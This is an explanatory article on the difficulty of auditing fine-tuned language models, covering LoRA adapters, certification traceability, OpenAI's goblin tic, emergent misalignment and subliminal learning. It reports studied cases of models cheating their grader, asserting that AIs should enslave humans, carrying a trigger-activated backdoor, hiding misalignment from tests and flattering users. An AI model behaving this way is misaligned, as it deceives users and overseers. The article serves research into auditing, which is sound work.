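# Why fine-tuned language models are hard to audit after deployment, and what car and aircraft certification asks of them

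## Fine-tuning, auditing and traceability explained

A fine-tuned language model is a general-purpose language model, called the base model, that someone has trained further for a particular job, such as answering a bank's customers or turning a driver's spoken request into commands for a car. Fine-tuning changes some or all of the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output. An audit is an examination, by the developer or an outsider, of whether the model behaves as its maker claims, and why. Auditors can read the code of ordinary software, but for a fine-tuned model they have at most the weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why the model gave a particular answer. This problem is most serious in aircraft and cars, where certifiers expect traceability, meaning documented links in both directions between each requirement, the part that implements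 it and the test that checks it.

### From text to a probability for the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one or a punctuation mark. Software splits the input into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the vectors by large tables of weights (matrices), mixes in information from earlier tokens and applies simple non-linear functions. The intermediate numbers computed for a given input are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay the same until someone trains the model again.

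After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the end of the text into a score z for every token in the vocabulary. A function known as softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, "approve", "refer" and "decline", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A program then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. A long answer takes hundreds of these steps, and none of them runs a rule such as "if the applicant's income is below this figure, decline".

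### What fine-tuning does to the weights

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example inputs and the outputs it wants, such as several thousand customer letters and the replies that experienced staff wrote. For each token of a wanted reply, the training software computes a loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model currently gives that token. If the wanted word in the example above were "refer", the loss would be −ln 0.245, or about 1.41. The software then calculates how a small change in each trainable weight would affect the loss, and adjusts all of these weights slightly to lower it. Over many examples, "refer" becomes more probable after letters of this kind. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the wanted tokens, so training can change the weights in ways that don't reflect the staff's reason for writing "refer".

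In reward training, the model generates several answers to a prompt instead of learning from an example answer, and a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores each one. Training raises the probability of the tokens in high-scoring answers and lowers it for the others. Because the score usually applies to a whole answer, a phrase that happened to appear in high-scoring answers can become more common even if it didn't improve them. Supervised training leaves an auditor with texts to read, while reward training leaves prompts, answers and scores, sometimes with no record of why the grader gave the score.

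Either method can adjust every weight, but developers often train a small add-on, an adapter, instead. Hu and colleagues proposed the most familiar kind in *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation. They keep an original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learn a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, the rank, is much smaller than d or k. Hu and colleagues based this on the hypothesis that adapting a model to a new task takes changes in only a few independent directions. The method is now common for large models, according to *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), and much of its appeal is that it saves memory. Standard training keeps two running averages for every weight it adjusts. This triples the memory needed just to load the weights, according to *Bayesian Low-rank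 Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023). With an adapter, training keeps these averages only for the adapter's own weights.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a realistic size for a language model, holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A have 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers each, so training sets 131,072 new numbers, less than 0.8% of the size of the matrix. In general, a rank-r adapter on an n by n matrix needs 2nr numbers instead of n² (*LoTR*, 2024). Those 131,072 numbers still adjust all 16.8 million weights, because every entry of BA is a sum of sixteen products, each of one number from B and one from A. Each number in B affects a row of 4096 weights, and each number in A affects a column.

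None of the new numbers is labelled with its purpose, and nobody could add the labels afterwards, because the individual numbers have no fixed meaning. Replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A, where M is any invertible 16 by 16 matrix, can change practically every number in the adapter while leaving the product BA and every answer the same. Only the product can have a function. An auditor can tell from its shape that the correction can push this matrix's output in at most 16 directions out of 4096, but the directions have no labels either, and there are many such matrices. An adapter on four matrices in each of 32 layers would have 128 corrections and 16.8 million trained numbers.

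Training usually begins with B set to zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first. After training, the developer typically adds the product BA to the original weights, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes. The resulting file contains ordinary matrices, with nothing to distinguish the original weights from the change. Someone who still has the base model can recover the change by subtracting the original weights, but this is impossible with the merged file alone.

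### What an auditor can see, and what an auditor can ask

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) define several kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and activations, compute how the output responds to each of them, and train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers records of how the model was developed, such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Some access falls between these levels, such as seeing token probabilities but not weights. White-box and outside-the-box access are independent, so an auditor may have all of a model's weights but none of its training examples. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access alone is insufficient for a rigorous audit. When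 they wrote, in early 2024, the publicly known external audits of leading private models relied on black-box access, supplemented at most by some summary documents.

The access an auditor needs depends on the question they are asking. Suppose an insurer uses a fine-tuned model to read accident reports, and the model blames a driver whom a court later clears. The question "Why did the model blame that driver?" can mean four different things.

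It can mean asking which version ran. To answer, the insurer needs a log that identifies the base model, the adapter, the standing instructions placed ahead of the report and the settings for picking tokens. A fingerprint of the weight file, a short code computed from its contents, settles most of this. The product's name is not enough, because one base model can serve several adapters with a controller choosing among them. *LoTR* mentions this arrangement as an advantage of the method. This is the easiest of the four questions to answer if someone kept the log, but it may be impossible to answer without one.

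An auditor may want to know which training data caused a behaviour. That takes outside-the-box access, which includes access to the data, but the data alone are not enough. Certain examples caused a behaviour if it would have been weaker or absent had the developer left them out. Searching the data for similar passages only identifies possible causes. The direct test is to retrain the model without those examples and compare the results, which takes time and money and which an outsider can seldom do.

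A third inquiry examines what happened inside the model between this report and this verdict. The auditor needs white-box access to record the activations, alter some of them and see whether the verdict changes. This might show that the words "ran a red light" accounted for the score, or that the driver's foreign name did. It would not show where in the training data the tendency came from.

Finally, an auditor can ask which requirement the behaviour serves. The insurer may have a rule that decisions on liability must rest on what the drivers did and never on gender or nationality. People made that rule, and if it is recorded anywhere, it is in a document. An auditor could trace the influence of the foreign name through every layer and still find no requirement that it served. Aircraft and car certification is mostly about this question, while most research on language models is about the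 data and the computation.

### A requirement, two lines of code and a test

Suppose a requirement for a car, R-12, reads: "Pressing the brake pedal shall switch off cruise control within 0.1 seconds." A programmer implements it on lines 40 and 41 of a file:

```
if brake_pressed:
    cruise_active = False
```

A test, T-12, runs the software at a simulated 100 km/h, presses the pedal and measures the delay. The engineers record that R-12 leads to lines 40 and 41 and that T-12 checks them, so if T-12 fails, they know which two lines to inspect. An auditor can follow these links forwards to confirm that every requirement has code and a test, and backwards to confirm that every line of code serves a requirement. If line 42 switches on the hazard lights and no requirement mentions them, the backward check finds it. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, such a line is extraneous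 code. It counts against the applicant even if it works correctly (Zietsman, 2026, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*).

Suppose a fine-tuned language model handles spoken requests in the same car, and the system shall hand back control when the driver asks it to. The developer fine-tunes the model on 5,000 ways of asking and tests it on 500 others, of which it gets 497 right. The requirement and the test are still there, but an adapter has replaced lines 40 and 41 between them, and every number in it contributes to the handling of every request. The developer could record that all the weights implement the requirement, but this entry would be useless because it would be equally true of every other requirement. No individual weight can be traced back to a requirement either, so an auditor can't find a behaviour that nobody asked for the way they could find line 42. The three failures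 also don't show which part of the model to fix. The usual remedy is more training, which shifts weights that all the other behaviours depend on, so the developer has to run all the other tests again.

Zietsman quotes a report from the European aviation regulator's work on neural networks, which says "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". He also blames random sampling, which can produce different outputs from the same input. That seems the lesser problem, because a developer can make outputs repeatable on controlled hardware by having the program always take the most probable token. Doing so would not supply the missing middle of the traceability chain.

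Some researchers have tried to build a middle link into the model. In *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability*, Kenny and Shah (2024) used models to classify an insurance company's accident statements as "insured driver liable", "not liable" or "liability split". Their unconstrained model (BERT, an older language model) was right 68.7% of the time. They then forced the classification to pass through eight expert-defined concepts, such as "claimant took no defensive action", and fixed in advance whether each concept counted for or against each verdict. Accuracy fell to 60.8%. The model's strongest concept match for a sentence agreed with the human label in 45.9% of cases, although the two labelling firms agreed with each other only 61.2% of the time. Another variant kept accuracy at 66.3% but matched the labelled concept in just 19.8% of cases. A developer can therefore build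 a partial link for a task with three possible verdicts, but the model becomes less accurate. It is much less clear how to do the same for a model that writes free text, because there is no short list of verdicts to attach the concepts to.

### Why deployment makes it harder

The company that deploys a fine-tuned model often did not train the base model. It may have full records of the few thousand examples it used for fine-tuning but no records of the much larger body of text used to train the base model. If it fine-tuned the model through a vendor's online service, it may not have the weights either. This problem also arises with older kinds of software. US banking agencies acknowledge in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) that a bank may not receive a vendor's underlying code, data or methodology.

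Language models also accept a far wider range of inputs than a part such as a brake pedal, which sends only a narrow range of signals. A message of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10⁴⁷⁰ forms. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones for any test programme to cover. Testers therefore have to guess which inputs matter, and users then type messages that the testers didn't try.

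The model may also change while it is in service. The deployer may retrain it on recent cases, or the vendor may retire the base model and offer a successor. An adapter is a correction to one particular W₀, so even if its dimensions match the new matrices, its effect on them is unknown until tested. Evidence gathered before the change describes a model that is no longer in use. Systems that act through several models and tools are harder still to audit, because the record of one decision is scattered among them. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compares how much of the evidence for a decision different systems can supply. Fixed rules supply all of it and conventional machine learning very little, while for AI agents the scheme no longer works. The comparison is analytical and does not measure working systems, but the order is plausible.

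Bank and medical-device regulators currently ask about the model as a whole. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The new text describes sound practice as documenting design choices and data selection, comparing outputs with real outcomes and monitoring the model in use. It excludes generative AI, and a bank that departs from it faces no supervisory criticism for that alone. For generative models, the framework that the national-bank supervisor gave its examiners in November (OCC, 2026) lists documentation and auditability among sixteen components, but it also sets no enforceable requirements. Canada is stricter. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) reported in July that banks and insurers there had under a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. In medicine, the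 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers plan changes to AI software in advance and then make them without a new application each time, as the law firm Ballard Spahr explains. The FDA has so far published only a discussion paper on generative AI devices, in August 2026, which *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes as neither draft nor final guidance. None of these documents requires a firm to link every requirement to the part of the model that meets it. Aircraft rules require that link for conventional software, and car safety standards follow the same pattern. A bank can review and reverse a loan decision, and a clinician often checks a device's output before it affects the patient. A wrong command to a vehicle at speed may leave no time for either, and thousands of vehicles share the same design. The maker therefore has to show before the first journey that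 the software does what the requirements call for and nothing else.

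## How OpenAI traced a habit of mentioning goblins back to training

A developer can sometimes find the cause of a model's behaviour after release, even though nobody can read it from the weights. From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. In *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, OpenAI traced the habit to a reward it had used to train "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose.

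OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, although it may have begun earlier. Users were complaining that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't look especially alarming at the time. No evaluation score had dropped and no training metric had spiked, so the discovery depended on user complaints and one employee's memory of some strange answers.

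### From a personality to a reward

Users and staff noticed a bigger jump in mentions of the creatures with GPT-5.4. In a second analysis, Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI took this as evidence that the habit didn't come from a general internet fashion, which should have spread more evenly. A third of the mentions still came from outside Nerdy.

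The Nerdy personality used a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed ahead of the user's message. In the prompt, OpenAI described the model as "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and asked for "playful use of language", which explained some of the whimsy. But mentions of goblins seemed to rise from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected a cause in the training that taught its models to follow personality instructions.

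OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reward training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

This is a measured association. The comparison was between answers to the same task, so the association can't come from some tasks inviting both creatures and high scores. However, the answers with creatures may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have scored those qualities higher. OpenAI could have separated the two explanations by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in otherwise identical answers and scoring them again, but it describes no such test. Under either explanation, training on this reward would have made the word more common.

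*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an earlier case at OpenAI, in which a team trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, until it steered every text towards a wedding party. The goblins were harder to trace than that obvious fault because they appeared in only some answers, and many small rewards had shaped the model.

### How the habit spread to other personalities

OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it still had to explain why goblins appeared without the prompt. It tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, so if mentions doubled with the prompt, they also roughly doubled without it, from a lower starting point. OpenAI concluded that the evidence "suggests" the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. This is an inference, because something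 else in the same training run could have raised both rates. OpenAI does not report a direct test, which would train two copies of the same intermediate model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of spread in controlled experiments. They fine-tuned small open models on answers that all contained "goblin", always with the same system prompt, and then measured how often the models used the word under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. Llama-3.1-8B used the word in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit mostly stayed confined to that prompt, where the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under the others.

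The result depended on the model's earlier training. Across three training prompts, the word "goblin" appeared in 0.4% of answers under other prompts. The researchers then repeated the exercise with a model that had already learned to say "goblin" with no added system prompt. That earlier training had brought the rate under other prompts to 46.4%, and the second round raised it to 68.0%.

A habit learned under one personality therefore doesn't always spread to others, and an investigator may need to know what the model had learned earlier. These models learned from example answers, whereas OpenAI used rewards. In a separate experiment with rewards, Zhao and colleagues found that a model trained under a programmer prompt learned to cheat its grader in 49.8% of answers. The habit spread completely to a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating, under which the model cheated in 53.6% of answers.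 This result makes OpenAI's inference plausible, though the experiments can't confirm what happened in OpenAI's own models.

### From one model's answers into the next model's training data

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers mention goblins, and the model then writes more answers that mention them. OpenAI uses some of these answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to use the word.

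A search of GPT-5.5's supervised training data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The creatures were in the data, but it is an inference that they caused the increase. A word search is much cruder than the methods that estimate which training examples caused an output. GPT-5.5 had also started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may have acted on it directly. The published figures don't separate this effect from that of the supervised data.

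*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt the last step of the loop. The researchers gave models a trait such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained new models on their predecessors' outputs. With supervised training, the trait mostly stayed level or faded. In the experiments that used free-form documents, it grew markedly in only 12 of 270 trials. It could grow reliably when the researchers used preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, and continued from the latest model each time. When they restarted from the original model in each round, the growth mostly vanished.

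Roe and colleagues' results suggest that reused answers can carry a habit into the next model without strengthening it, and that it is mainly rewards or preferences that strengthen it. OpenAI mentions preference data as another place where model-written answers may end up. Roe and colleagues studied broad traits in fairly small models, so a single word in a very large model might behave differently.

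In practice the two are hard to separate, because developers often use rewards to choose which answers to reuse. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this over 15 generations of a chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each new generation, Meta rebuilt one of its fine-tuning sets from recent user traffic, using reward models to help select the answers. To guard against tics, annotators marked phrases that recurred across responses, and Meta filtered out pairs of answers with very different lengths or emoji counts so that the preference model wouldn't learn to reward those features. Filters like these work for habits that developers anticipate, and few would have anticipated a habit of mentioning goblins.

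### What OpenAI did to remove the goblins

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out examples containing the creature words. Its account doesn't report how often a model trained with both changes mentioned goblins, so it doesn't show how well the changes worked.

They came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees testing that model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's standing prompt. Willison (2026) quotes the instruction, which bars the model from mentioning goblins, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported on the instruction after OpenAI posted it on GitHub with Codex's open-source code.

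An instruction doesn't change the model's weights. OpenAI even published a command that removes the instructions about goblins, for anyone who wants the model to mention them again. Instructions can also fail to fully suppress a trained behaviour. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to accept every harmful request, then gave it a prompt telling it to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2%, while the original model, given the same prompt, accepted none. A company that can't retrain a vendor's base model may have few options besides instructions, fine-tuning on top of the model, or filtering its output.

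### What an outside investigator would lack

OpenAI's inquiry drew on four kinds of evidence, and each supported a different step.

| Evidence OpenAI had | Step that needed it | What would have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Large volumes of usage data, sorted by personality | Measuring the rise and linking it to Nerdy | The goblins would have remained a collection of anecdotes |
| Reward scores for individual training answers | Identifying the Nerdy reward | Investigators might have blamed the Nerdy prompt alone |
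| Intermediate versions of the model, or answers saved from them | Comparing the rise with and without the Nerdy prompt | They would have had no evidence that the habit spread during training |
| The supervised training data | Finding creature words among GPT-5.5's examples | They could not have shown that the words had entered a later model's data, or filtered them out |

A carmaker using a vendor's base model would normally have none of this evidence except its own usage logs. An airline that buys a finished system might not have even those, and a regulator would have whatever it could compel the companies to hand over.

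When the Codex instruction attracted attention on 28 April, outsiders offered competing explanations. The blogger Scott Alexander came close when he guessed that a few human raters had liked goblin imagery and that training had overemphasised their feedback. Others suspected programmers' slang. The website Arena, which collects people's comparisons of models, confirmed from its own traffic that creature words had become more common, but it had no reward scores with which to explain the increase.

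The post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* shows what someone with only black-box access could do in about an hour. Its author asked five GPT models what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, and two of the 100 answers mentioned goblins. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all 20 times. The author took this as evidence against a training artefact and leaned towards thinking that coding personas brought out the goblins. OpenAI's own findings pointed to training. Small samples can easily miss a habit like this. If a model used the word in one answer out of 200, a batch of ten answers would miss it 95% of the time.

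Outsiders may also be unable to tell which model they are testing. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that Xiaomi replaced a model on 25 September 2026 without changing the name that customers' software used to call it. Anyone comparing word counts from before and after that date would have been comparing two models without knowing it.

### Errors that leave no distinctive word

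The goblin habit was harmless, and a computer could easily count it in millions of responses, although some judgement was still necessary, as the frogs showed. OpenAI also had to explain only why a word had become more common overall. An investigator has to explain one particular answer after a crash, and knowing the cause of a general tendency may not be enough to do that.

Suppose a car's voice assistant fails to hand back control once in every 100,000 requests, when a driver phrases the request unusually. Testers would need about 300,000 typical requests to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, and a person or a reliable program would have to check whether the car responded correctly to each one. OpenAI could sort its training answers by searching for "goblin", but people investigating the car's failure would have no obvious word to search for in the training data, so they would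 first have to build a test that separates good answers from bad ones. They would need hundreds of thousands of requests again to confirm a repair.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users without good reason, raises the same difficulty. Wu and colleagues point out that counting phrases can't detect it, because someone has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted. In 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to an earlier model, GPT-4o, because the model had become too validating. Standard evaluations and preference signals had missed the problem. Zhao and colleagues could measure sycophancy because they knew what to test for. In their training examples, users proposed correct answers to arithmetic problems and the assistant praised them, which looks harmless. The fault appeared only when they tested the models on users with wrong answers. Under the prompt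 used in training, the models confirmed 67.1% of the wrong answers, averaged over three training prompts.

Some errors do leave a sign that a computer can count. In November 2026, TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* described a report from the testing company Vals. The report's author told The Economist that "Models swear when stuck, and mostly to themselves". A developer could search its logs for swearing to find tasks that had gone badly. But if a voice assistant misunderstood a driver and carried on as usual, its log would probably contain no such sign.

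## Two experiments in which the training data did not reveal the model's behaviour

OpenAI could trace the goblins partly because the word appeared in its training answers. In two other experiments, the researchers had every example they used for fine-tuning, but a careful reader of those examples would still have had little chance of predicting what the model did afterwards. In one, a model that learned to write faulty program code also gave harmful answers about everyday life. In the other, a model that learned to continue lists of numbers began to name the owl as its favourite animal.

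### Insecure code and harmful answers

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that consisted only of code with a security flaw. Nothing in the examples mentioned security. In one example, the request was for a function that copies a file, and the code in the answer did this but also let every user of the computer read, change and run the copy.

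After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks, as expected. The researchers then asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm and coherence. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. It asserted that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and recommended illegal acts. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

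They compared this model with three others:

- One learned from similar examples with secure code.
- One learned to comply with harmful requests.
- One learned from the same insecure code, but the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security.

None of the three became broadly harmful in the same way. The last comparison matters most for an audit, because someone who checked only the answers would find identical flaws in both datasets, though only one made the model broadly harmful. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the intent the examples imply, since in one dataset the assistant helps a user who wants flawed code, and in the other it sabotages a user by slipping in flaws they don't want.

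The researchers' first tests also missed some of the harm. When they asked for answers in the form of Python code, every model trained on insecure code gave harmful answers more often, including models that had seemed unaffected. They also trained a model to misbehave only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a chosen word.

The experiment was artificial in that every training answer was bad and a language model had written the data. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, mixed good and bad examples in sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared once 75% of the code examples were insecure, but 25% was enough when the bad examples were subtly wrong health advice. Incorrect answers are therefore a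 risk even as a minority of the data, and subtle ones are harder to spot.

### What changed inside the models

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in GPT-4o's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature is a direction in the activations, and researchers interpret it by reading the texts that activate it most. The team picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after the model was trained on bad examples. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations and checked whether the answers became harmful.

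Ten features had the strongest effects, and the researchers named the most powerful one "toxic persona" because it responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it suppressed the harmful answers of the fine-tuned models. The researchers propose that the model had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Strengthening a malicious character makes bad code or bad advice more probable, which lowers the training loss, but it also brings out the character's other behaviour.

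The same feature gave an early warning. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, a level at which tests of the model's answers still showed no misalignment. But the researchers already knew what behaviour they were looking for, and they say an unknown fault would be harder to find.

The effect was easy to reverse. Another 35 training steps, each on four examples of secure code, reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. But on a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours hadn't fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, reports that training on bad advice also weakens features associated with the normal assistant. Strengthening one of these features brought misalignment below 1% in all the affected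 models. The effect may also be preventable. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), blocking a small set of directions during fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They measured how far each test question lay from the training examples in the original model's activations. Questions closer to the training examples tended to get more harmful answers after training. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Prompting a model to act as an evil character produced no such pattern. When they rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.

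If misalignment has a single internal cause, auditors could detect it with a single alarm. Wang and colleagues' toxic-persona feature separated every misaligned version of GPT-4o they tested from the aligned ones. Li and colleagues found less agreement in open models. In one model, the direction associated with misalignment after training on medical advice had almost nothing in common with the direction after training on insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more harmful. The two teams used different models and tools, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but auditors can't assume that an alarm that works for one model and type of data will work for others.

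In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to trace the features that caused misalignment to their source. They searched a million web documents for those that most activated these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. An auditor searching for sinister content would have flagged both datasets, and the search wouldn't have shown which one would reliably cause misalignment.

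### Harmless data can also weaken safety training

Researchers knew before these experiments that fine-tuning could have unwanted side effects. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that it could make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests, even when the training data were harmless and the developer had no bad intent.

Later work distinguishes this problem from emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code models usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, so they could have passed a test that measured only refusals. In their experiments, a version of the Qwen coding model that had never been trained as an assistant also became misaligned. This counts against the explanation in the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), that fine-tuning merely wears away earlier safety training.

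Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o began to give slightly incoherent and misaligned answers after five to ten training steps on harmless, human-written datasets. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that changes to the training method reduce emergent misalignment without eliminating it. Some changes only hide it, so the model passes standard tests but misbehaves when a particular context triggers the misalignment.

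### A preference passed on through numbers

Betley and colleagues also made a model misaligned by training it on lists of numbers. They told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue 14,927 sequences of numbers, and trained another copy on the results, leaving out the instruction. An alert reader of the lists might have become suspicious, because they often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

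Cloud and colleagues removed even that sort of clue in an experiment they reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. They called the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it with open models:

1. A model known as the teacher receives a prompt telling it that it loves a certain animal.
2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of random three-digit numbers.
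3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A second model, the student, is fine-tuned on the remaining lists, without the prompt about the animal.
5. The researchers ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

When the teacher's animal was the owl, the student named it more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% for a model without this training, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. The student was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or simple arithmetic instead of number lists. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) notes that misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

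The effect is most reliable when teacher and student start from the same model, and a mathematical result offers a reason. The version in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) starts with weights θ₀ that both models share. The teacher's weights are θ₀ + εd, where d is a direction of length 1 and ε is how far the teacher has moved. Training on the teacher's lists moves the student by a small amount δ. The squared distance between the two models then changes by

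‖δ − εd‖² − ε² = ‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ·d)

For a small enough step, ‖δ‖² is negligible, so the student moves closer to the teacher whenever δ·d is positive, meaning the step points partly in the teacher's direction. Imitation tends to produce such steps. The two models began with the same weights, so their outputs differ only because the teacher has moved by εd. If J is the table showing how each output responds to each weight, one small training step of size η on the squared difference between the outputs gives δ = ηεJᵀJd, so δ·d = ηε‖Jd‖², which can't be negative.

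A model with two weights, a and b, shows how a student can acquire a preference from unrelated training data. Let the model's number output be a + b and its preference for owls be a. Teacher and student both start with the two weights at zero. Raising the teacher's a to 0.1 raises its number output to 0.1, and the student is then trained to match that output. Both weights affect the output equally, so training raises each to 0.05, and the student ends up with half the teacher's preference for owls although it was trained only on the number. In a student with a different starting point, the preference might depend on a third weight that doesn't affect the number output. That student could match the numbers perfectly and acquire no preference.

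The theorem gives the direction of a small step but doesn't show that the step will be large enough to change any answers. In the owl experiments, a prompt had created the teacher's preference without changing its weights. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, and that with an adapter it depended on the adapter's rank and the prompt. In their experiment with wolves, the untrained student mentioned a wolf in 8.9% of answers. The prompts in the table identified the model as either Qwen or ChatGPT.

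| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | None | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way to transmit behaviour. This makes deliberate attacks less worrying, but it also means an audit could miss the behaviour. A developer who trained with the ChatGPT prompt and tested with the Qwen prompt would see no sign of a preference that appeared in nearly every answer under the original prompt. Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether their explanation applies to the OpenAI models in the original experiment, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

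Researchers still disagree about the mechanism and about whether the effect requires a particular kind of training algorithm. One account in *Subliminal Steering* attributes the effect to the few positions in a list where teachers with different preferences would choose different numbers. Even the shared starting point may not be essential, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which a trait passed between different models when the training questions covered a wide range of subjects. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that favourite animals and trees are simple traits and that more complex ones need study.

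### Estimating which examples caused an answer

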